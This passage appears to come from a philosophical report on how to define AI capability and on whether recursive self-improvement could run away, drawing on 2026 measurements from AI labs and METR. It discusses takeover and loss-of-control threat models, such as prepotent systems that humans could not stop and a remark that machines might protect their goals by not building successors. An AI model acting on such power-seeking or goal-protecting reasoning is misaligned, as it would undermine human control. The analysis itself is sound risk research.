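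Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of being intelligent, so they choose weights that reward it on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, these weights are hard to justify.

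The measure rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage that every agent gets a number, so agents can be compared "on a single scale".

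They can't say where people would score on this scale. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses, so they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If so, the score would be a poor guide to who controls the Earth, since people have far more control over it than simple learning algorithms do. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. You would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no specific knowledge of our world, while an ordinary self-driving system starts with a good deal.

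### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Legg and Hutter therefore define complexity relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two.

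The ranking of agents can change even with a fixed limit. Suppose only two environments matter, P and Q. One agent earns 0.9 in P and 0.1 in Q, and another earns the reverse. If P takes 3 bits to describe and Q takes 6, the first agent's overall score is about 0.114 and the second's is about 0.027. On a different machine, P might take 6 bits and Q 3, which would reverse the scores. A larger shift of ten bits would multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

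Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as people chose simple machines. But eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for some reference machines AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

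The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action, whatever it is, leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If we give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Using a related construction, Leike and Hutter show that an agent that does nothing can come as close as we like to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

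These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One researcher tried to derive the answer from how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation does not converge on an answer. We could accept only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This is a mathematical form of the difficulty that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised for any weighted measure of intelligence.

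The proof allows sensible weightings to agree on some comparisons. An agent that does well almost everywhere may beat a random agent on every machine that anyone would seriously propose. But sensible weightings can reverse comparisons between people and a lopsided system like System A.

Legg and Hutter's definition also can't be computed exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. They say it isn't a test and suggest approximating it by generating environments at random, scoring the agent in each and weighting the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) attempts this and says that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The informal idea of effectiveness is still usable despite these problems, provided that anyone who uses it states the range of environments and doesn't expect one number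 to cover them all.

### A profile in place of a score

The simplest alternative is a capability profile, which lists what a system can do in each domain, as in the table, without adding up the scores. In a footnote, Häggström applies dominance to a single agent before and after a change, counting the agent as more intelligent if it improves on at least one dimension and gets worse on none.

Suppose an upgrade raises System A's persuasion score from 3 to 6. By Häggström's definition, it has become more intelligent. With equal weights, its average is now 5.7, the same as the experts' average. Anyone worried about control would want to know that System A now beats the experts at research and persuasion but still can't fix a pump, and a single average doesn't show this.

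People can also test each entry in a profile. The drawback is that many profiles can't be ranked overall. If a second upgrade made System A far better at research and slightly worse at repair, Häggström's definition would not count the upgrade as an increase in intelligence, although the system might be much more dangerous.

One thing can be clearly better than another without being better in every respect. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that many things determine which house is better to live in, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. The mansion may cost more to heat, but few sensible weightings would put the shack ahead. System A isn't clearly more capable than people in this way, but a future AI system might be, and critics of the single scale have given no reason why one couldn't be.

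Somebody still has to choose the domains, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, we can construct an environment that leads them to a point where their actions differ and then rewards only one agent's action, so even a far worse agent can come out ahead. Dominance is informative only after we exclude such contrived environments and list the domains we care about. Some abilities may not fit on a shared list. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports the view that AI systems can exceed humans on some dimensions while being different, rather than better or worse, on others.

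A profile describes only performance, so it also leaves open whether a system understands what it is doing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rejects purely behavioural criteria of intelligence because they can't distinguish two systems that reach the same results by very different procedures. Legg and Hutter reply to this sort of complaint that they don't care whether an agent's internal workings look intelligent, as long as it performs well across many environments.

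For an argument about danger, Legg and Hutter seem mostly right, because a system that can break into a power station does the same damage however it works. But how a system works matters when we predict what it will do outside its tests. As Leike and Hutter point out, an agent could score almost as well as AIXI just by memorising AIXI's early moves. Once those ran out, the agent would have no way to choose its next move.

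Profiles can also miss what a system will learn later. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, when the adult can do more but the child learns quickly. A profile of present performance would put the adult ahead on nearly everything. If the danger comes from what a machine learns after release, the profile needs a separate entry for speed of learning. Carlsmith thinks the usual contrast between "AGI" and "narrow AI" too easily confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them.

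### Beating the best humans at tasks that bring power

A full profile could have thousands of entries, most of them irrelevant to control, so Carlsmith asks about only some of them. He says a system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best people at some group of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuading or manipulating people, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system if they can automate the tasks more or less fully.

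Repairing machinery isn't among his examples, so System A's low score there wouldn't count against it. If the experts in the table are the best in the world and System A can do the whole job of research without their help, it qualifies on research alone.

Carlsmith wants to identify systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously as a possible cause of nearly everyone's disempowerment. He thinks a system could qualify without matching people at everything, so he requires neither human-level AI nor superintelligence. He also finds the alternative terms unclear. "Human-level AI" can mean a system as intelligent as a human in some generic sense, a system that can do anything a given human can do, or a stage at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He remarks that "AGI" sometimes means little more than "the big AI thing".

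Advanced capabilities are only one of three conditions in Carlsmith's argument. The system must also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and it must understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo plans its moves but fails the last condition, for the reason Müller and Cannon gave about chess programs. Because Carlsmith makes planning and this wider understanding separate requirements, someone can dispute each on its own.

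Carlsmith warns that his definition includes weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. System A may be one of these, since it would struggle to persuade anyone to do anything. He chose a condition that is closer to necessary for danger than sufficient. He hasn't heard of a capability threshold that is both, and doubts that one exists. Among the stricter options, he prefers the point at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people, but he doesn't think AI has to reach that point to be dangerous.

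This warning matters when estimating the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that people will build systems that meet the weak condition, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. A stricter condition might have a 40% chance of being met and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is. Both give an overall risk of 8%. But someone who argues for the first premise with weak systems in mind, and for the later ones with strong systems in mind, would multiply 80% by 20% and get 16%. This mistake comes from changing the definition of "advanced" partway through, as happened with "intelligence" in the argument that Müller and Cannon criticised.

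Restatements can loosen the condition further. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) summarises the capability premise as the claim that some systems will perform many important tasks at or above human level. This version is easier to remember, but it leaves out what the tasks are important for and uses "human level" instead of a comparison with the best humans at particular tasks.

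Carlsmith's condition is partly measurable, because testers could compare a machine with leading scientists or hackers. But deciding which tasks bring significant power takes judgement, and he admits the answer can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

### Defining AI by its effects

We could avoid choosing tasks altogether and name AI by its effects on the world. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does this with the term "transformative AI", which roughly means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, on the online forum LessWrong, explains that this term refers to a system's effects, while "superintelligence" and "AGI" refer to what a system can do. We can therefore use it without deciding what intelligence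 is, or whether one system or a million caused the change.

The term "transformative AI" has still caused confusion. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because so many writers announce a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, says it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of AI, credits the definition to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy but adds the condition that the transition must take a much shorter time. Karnofsky himself made the effect more specific by describing a capability. His detailed version of the definition includes systems that can do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, without human help.

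In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger define a narrower effect that is closer to loss of control. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. All prepotent AI is therefore transformative, but transformative AI that people could still halt isn't prepotent.

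They deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but they think his arguments assume something close to a rational agent, and that a system could be a serious threat without all the abilities superintelligence requires. Their example is a virus that kills a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. The virus only has to get past the immune system, which is a problem in one domain, and the animal dies as a side effect of the virus copying itself.

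Critch and Krueger name three classes of capability that might each be enough for prepotence. A technologically autonomous system would outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. A fast enough replicator would use up the Earth's resources before people could intervene. A system with enough social skill could manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. The first is a much higher bar than Carlsmith's. We can't tell from System A's 9 against 5 whether it could outdo all of the world's researchers working together.

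Defining AI systems by their effects is hard to use for prevention. If we can confirm that a system is prepotent only by deploying it and failing to stop it, the test comes too late. Critch and Krueger include failing to recognise prepotence before deployment among their routes to catastrophe, and they allow that a system already in use might become prepotent later. The strict wording also leaves out systems that people could stop at every stage but don't, for instance because they can't agree. Critch and Krueger note that humanity could die out this way and say that this may be very important, but they set it aside.

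Carlsmith objects that defining AI by its effects describes the result he is trying to forecast, not its cause. AI that disempowered everyone, for example, would certainly be transformative. But "transformative AI will transform the world" is true by definition, so it gives no reason to expect transformative AI.

| Replacement | Can we compare it with people? | Can we measure it? | Does it bring back a single scale? | Is it circular? |
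|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for effectiveness | In principle, but nobody knows the human score | Only roughly | Yes, with weights that depend on the reference machine | Partly, because it counts success at reaching goals |
| Capability profile and dominance | Domain by domain, and overall only in clear cases | Yes, for each listed task | No | No, if the list comes first |
| Advanced capabilities | Yes, with the best humans at certain tasks | Yes for the tasks, but the link to power needs judgement | No, unless someone adds the tasks up | Slightly, because it mentions power |
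| Definition by effect | With humanity's impact as a whole | Not reliably before the effect | No | Yes, if we use it to explain the effect |

A capability profile looks like the best choice for most of the argument, with Carlsmith's condition used to decide which entries to examine first. "Prepotent" is a useful name for the outcome that people fear. The premise about control still needs an idea of effectiveness across many environments, which makes circularity a more serious problem than it appears from the table.

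### Does the more effective side win by definition?

If "effective" means good at getting one's way, the claim that the more effective side will win a conflict between machines and people is true by definition. We learn nothing about machines from it, and we could find out which side was more effective only by waiting to see who won. Similarly, the claim that strong wrestlers tend to win is uninformative if "strong" just means likely to win at wrestling, but it is informative, and sometimes false, if "strong" means able to lift a certain weight.

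Legg and Hutter partly answer this by separating acting intelligently from succeeding on a particular occasion. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say "Yes" every time, but doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

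On this view, effectiveness is expected success over many environments, so the more effective side can lose a particular contest. This makes the argument less circular but doesn't quite remove the circularity. If conflicts between machines and people count heavily in the total, the score already contains much of the conclusion it is supposed to support.

It works better to name the tasks and conditions before looking at who wins. For example, we might ask whether a system can, within a week and without human help, find an unknown flaw in a well-defended computer network and use it to get in. We can test this without referring to control over people. The further claim that such a system could stop its operators from switching it off is then a prediction that could be wrong, perhaps because the operators can cut the power.

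Carlsmith mostly follows this rule. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he explicitly excludes being better at "achieving objectives". His definition of advanced capabilities is closer to circular, since it selects tasks by the power they grant. But these tasks grant power in today's world, which leaves open whether a machine that performs them would gain power itself or its owners would.

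Claims about specific tasks are less general than claims about general intelligence. Good could say that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity without predicting which activity would cause trouble. A claim about hacking covers only hacking, under conditions like those of the test, and a system might defeat us through an ability that nobody thought to list. For instance, Critch and Krueger list fast replication as a dangerous capability, but someone listing intellectual skills would probably leave it out.

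A fixed list can also make a system look more capable than it is. Legg and Hutter compare this to defining randomness by a set of tests, when someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They also describe a computer made up of specialised routines for the common types of IQ question, which might get a respectable score but be "next to useless" at anything else.

We can recover some of the generality by fixing the range of tasks in advance and keeping the specific tasks secret until the test. If a system does well on many tasks that nobody prepared it for, that is evidence of broad effectiveness, and it doesn't require defining effectiveness as winning. But someone still has to choose the range, and the results support the premise about control only as far as the tasks resemble what the machine would face when people tried to stop it.

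## Restating the claim of runaway growth

A capability profile describes what a system can do now, but the premise about self-improvement requires some quantity to grow from one generation of machines to the next. A profile has many entries and no total that could serve as that quantity. Good avoided the problem by treating machine design as one part of intelligence and assuming that all the parts would grow together.

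Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first restated Good's argument in terms of intelligence. He imagined a sequence of systems, each creating a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed step. The sequence continues only if a more intelligent system is also a better designer by at least as much. Chalmers called this a proportionality thesis and considered it the argument's most crucial assumption. He then wrote a short section, "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing or that anyone can compare it between people and machines.

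### One capacity that grows and one that matters

Chalmers restates the claim using two capacities, G and H. He assumes that G amplifies itself, so an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to build systems that have it. (This G is not the general factor from psychology, which is written with a small g.) H is some capacity we care about. He also assumes that we can build systems with more G than we have, and that large enough increases in G bring increases in H. If these assumptions hold and nothing stops the systems from using their abilities, both G and H will explode.

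Good's argument used intelligence for both G and H. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H, so the argument doesn't require adding programming, navigation and wisdom into a total. He thinks it isn't unreasonable to suppose that we can write a program that programs better than we do, that this program could write a better one, and that better programmers would also be better at various kinds of reasoning.

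Separating the two capacities also shows why people would care about the explosion. A series of ever better programmers would matter little if it led to nothing else. People hope for or fear growth in other abilities, such as doing science, building weapons, taking over the world or being happy, and most of these don't amplify themselves. For example, being happier doesn't make a person better at building happy machines. These abilities will explode only if increases in G also increase them, which Chalmers finds more plausible for science than for happiness.

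G can also lead to H indirectly, if it comes with the ability to create other systems that have H. For example, a miserable designer might still know how to build happy machines. Similarly, a system that was good only at AI research might be able to build another that was excellent at something dangerous, such as hacking.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) concludes from Chalmers's argument that the dispute over general intelligence is a "red herring" here. That seems right about whether general intelligence exists. But we still have to find out whether any capacity amplifies itself and what else comes with it, which the word "intelligence" obscured.

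### Deriving the explosion

Chalmers makes the argument precise by letting G and H be measures that assign every system a positive number. He then needs four definitions.

- **Strict tracking.** G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 50% more G must have at least 50% more H.
- **Loose tracking.** G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. A small gain in H may take an enormous gain in G, but no level of H stays out of reach.
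- **Design capacity.** G′(x) is the highest G that system x could give to a system it creates.
- **Self-amplification.** G is self-amplifying, relative to a starting system, if that system can create something with more G than itself and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from it. A system is downstream if it comes from the starting system through a chain of creations in which G keeps rising.

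Suppose our programming ability is 100 and the best programmer we can build scores 120.

1. We build that system, AI₁. It has 1.2 times our G.
2. By strict tracking, AI₁ also has at least 1.2 times our design capacity. Ours was 120, so AI₁ can build a system, AI₂, with a G of at least 144.
3. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, which can build a system with at least 172.8, and to every system after it. Each generation multiplies G by at least 1.2, so G eventually passes any level we name.
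4. By loose tracking, some level of G is enough for any level of H, so H eventually passes any level too.

The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the second step, which uses strict tracking to extend a fact about us to every later machine. The starting point is also more demanding than it looks, because the "we" who build AI₁ are in practice a company or a whole research field with its computers. A machine that programs better than any single employee may add little to what they can build together.

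Chalmers loosens the assumptions. Strict tracking only has to hold within some type of system, such as one family of designs. If a hundredfold rise in G is enough to leave people far behind, the tracking only has to last until G has risen that much. In principle, the chain could start from a system well below human level overall if that system could improve itself, although Chalmers isn't sure that any such system exists.

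### Twenty-six generations, or a ceiling of 21%

If G grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, a hundredfold rise takes 26 generations, since 1.2²⁵ is about 95 and 1.2²⁶ is about 114. If the H we care about needs a thousandfold rise in G, reaching it takes 38 generations.

The derivation doesn't give a date. Twenty-six generations take 26 years if each takes a year, but only one year if each takes two weeks. Chalmers treats speed separately, so a faster machine with the same abilities doesn't have more G. Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers, likewise separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. The two explosions could combine. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, but he thinks machines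 could still go far beyond people before reaching a physical limit.

The result is very different if the gains shrink. Suppose the first generation raises G by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. After three generations G is up by about 18%, and it never rises by more than about 21%. Suppose instead that the gains shrink more slowly, running 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, so that the hundredth gain is a hundredth of the first. G then grows without limit, but a hundredfold rise takes roughly 60 billion billion generations.

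### The scale that G still needs

Whether gains shrink can depend on how we measure them. Chalmers admits that if his original argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some other measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

The same problem affects G. In the example above, G goes from 100 to 120 to 144. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.079 and 2.158. Each generation adds a fixed 0.079, so the percentage gain falls from about 4% at the start to about 2% after 26 generations, and the hundredfold rise in G becomes a doubling. Strict tracking fails on this measure, because AI₁ scores 3.96% more than we do but has only 3.81% more design capacity.

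Rescaling can also produce explosive growth. If a score rises steadily from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, then 2 to the power of that score rises from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, doubling at each step.

Changing the measure doesn't change the machines, so it can't make them more or less dangerous. But "proportionate" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a measure. Chalmers replies that we should use only measures that fit our intuitions well enough for the conclusion to mean what we want it to mean. This requirement is hard to meet for general intelligence, since critics deny that we have any such intuitions about machines. It is easier to meet for a narrower capacity such as programming ability, which we could measure by how long a system takes to finish a fixed job. "Twice as fast" would then have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions.

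So the restatement still needs a scale, but only for G. H needs only an order from less to more, because H loosely tracks G if increasing G enough raises H past every level, and taking the logarithm of H doesn't change whether this happens. Nobody has to rank minds as a whole. Still, Kelly or Chilson and Schwitzgebel could ask about programming ability what they asked about intelligence. Programming includes finding errors, designing large systems and guessing which approach will work, and a machine could be ten times faster than we are at one of these and no faster at another.

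### Where the argument could fail

Chalmers summarises his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and he sorts the obstacles by which part they would remove.

Structural obstacles would mean that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. We might already be close to the highest possible G, or we might not be good enough designers to build anything better than ourselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the limit, but he takes diminishing returns more seriously.

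Correlation obstacles would mean that an explosion in G brings little growth in other capacities. For example, programming ability might grow rapidly without a matching gain in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Chalmers calls the amount of correlation a substantive open question, though he suspects there will be enough to make the explosion interesting.

Manifestation obstacles would stop systems from using abilities they have. A war or a shortage of energy or money could do this. People might also choose not to build more capable machines, or governments might forbid it. The machines themselves might decline to build successors, perhaps because they see it isn't in their interests. Häggström expects a machine to want to protect its goal, which would give it a reason to be careful about creating something more capable with a different goal. Chalmers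 thinks motives are the obstacle most likely to prevent an explosion.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the structural obstacles are much more serious than Chalmers allows. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. But he disputes the claim that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He notes that Chalmers may be able to restate the argument without relying on general intelligence, but most of Thorstad's objections apply to G just as well.

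Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are warier and swim deeper. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Chip makers' research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and they kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, by vastly increasing labour and spending. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it.

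He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the computation runs only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and it faces physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, citing work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. But chess ratings are logarithmic, because every 400 points of advantage multiplies the expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The gains in chess look linear partly because of the rating scale, though Thorstad is surely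 right that a chip with 33 million times as many transistors isn't 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad's critique of Chalmers's evidence is harder to answer. Chalmers supports proportionality by observing that Turing seems only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also switches between intelligence and design ability, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't save it, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything and his own design ability may have been far above average.

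Thorstad is also unconvinced by Bostrom's case for an explosion. Bostrom treats an AI's rate of improvement as the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. One of his examples is a computer copy of a human brain, which engineers might improve quickly once they had a working version. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come fast but sees no reason to expect them to continue, and Bostrom concedes that returns may soon diminish.

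The computer scientist Drew McDermott had made an earlier version of the objection, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases would approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers that his argument assumes each increase has a minimum size, so the mathematical point doesn't apply, but he agrees that someone can doubt the assumption. He expects more capable systems to keep inventing new methods instead of extending one method until it runs out, which in Thorstad's terms would mean finding new ponds. He also thinks that the speed and number of systems could matter even near the limit, for instance if a machine did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years.

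In the same reply, Chalmers calls proportionality the key issue and admits that he has no knockdown argument. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could teach even better teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. One reason to doubt this is that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better. AI design may be different, but anyone who predicts runaway growth has to show that it is.

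Thorstad makes a good case against growth over many orders of magnitude, but the argument about risk may not need that much growth. Chalmers defined superintelligence as intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system well short of that, with a few times the research ability of a leading company, might already be dangerous. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

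### When feedback sustains itself

The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this dispute into a condition that researchers could measure. The quantity that grows in their model is algorithmic efficiency, A. If new methods reach the same capability with half the training compute (the processing power used to train a model), A has doubled. G needs this kind of scale. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

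They ask how much the flow of new improvements increases when A rises by 1%, with the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. In their basic model of AI research the answer is

E = ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃

- ε₁ is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, as a percentage. It is low when earlier discoveries leave only hard ones behind.
- ε₂ is the percentage increase in the flow of improvements when AI capability rises by 1%.
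- ε₃ is the percentage increase in AI capability when A rises by 1%.

If E is above 1, growth accelerates without outside help. If ε₁ is 0.4, ε₂ is 1 and ε₃ is 0.5, then E is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful for research and ε₂ rises to 1.4, E becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up.

Suppose A starts out growing at 20% a year, compounded continuously.

| E | Years until A has risen a hundredfold | Growth rate by then |
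|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 2% a year |
| 1 | 23 | 20% a year |
| 1.5 | 9 | 200% a year |

With E at 1.5, the formula gives an infinite value after ten years, which means only that E can't stay that high. Thorstad mentions a famous model from 1960 in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if its accelerating growth continued. With E at 0.5, progress slows but has no ceiling like the 21% above.

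If every generation takes the same time and outside inputs stay fixed, Chalmers's strict tracking amounts to E being at least 1. The formula also avoids much of the rescaling problem, because switching to a logarithmic measure of AI capability changes ε₂ and ε₃ by opposite factors and leaves their product the same. Only A has to be measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful.

The model supports Thorstad on one point. Economists estimate ε₁ to be well below 1 across traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI also find that it isn't enough by itself to produce runaway growth, so the outcome depends on how much AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion, contrary to Good's "unquestionably", because each improvement could still be harder than the last.

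They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. Over ten points, gains of 9% multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% multiply it by about 4. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but they also see evidence that it has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will reach the 15% threshold soon.

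### AI research ability as G

In 2026, AI research ability is the obvious candidate for G, because AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. Anthropic also says that its Claude models write 80% of the code it adds to its own software.

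Anthropic also reports that its employees merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), explains that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

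Figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show that AI agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work. Thorstad's bottlenecks matter most in this situation, because the tasks that haven't sped up limit overall progress.

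METR published outside evidence in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 would put AI's contribution at about 0.7.

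This is a bigger effect than Anthropic had reported. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company said in August it didn't believe its models were yet producing two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the September safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR attributes its own higher figure to the newer, unreleased models it included.

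The twofold figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. The comparison also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. On a rescaled index, the acceleration could be larger or smaller.

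Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public that same month. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but outsiders still can't check it.

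Employees' own impressions don't help much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People can save a lot of time on work that matters little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes, but would never have spent days building it by hand. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers earlier in the year how much more value they created with AI, not just how much faster they worked.

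Even if progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, this doesn't show that AI research ability amplifies itself in Chalmers's sense. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with staff and compute held fixed, but real companies keep adding both. They cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that staff at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. We also can't infer from one doubling whether the next improvement in AI will speed up research by as much again.

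*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that compound over later generations, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. So neither the doubling at Anthropic nor a year of steady progress would show whether the number is above 1.

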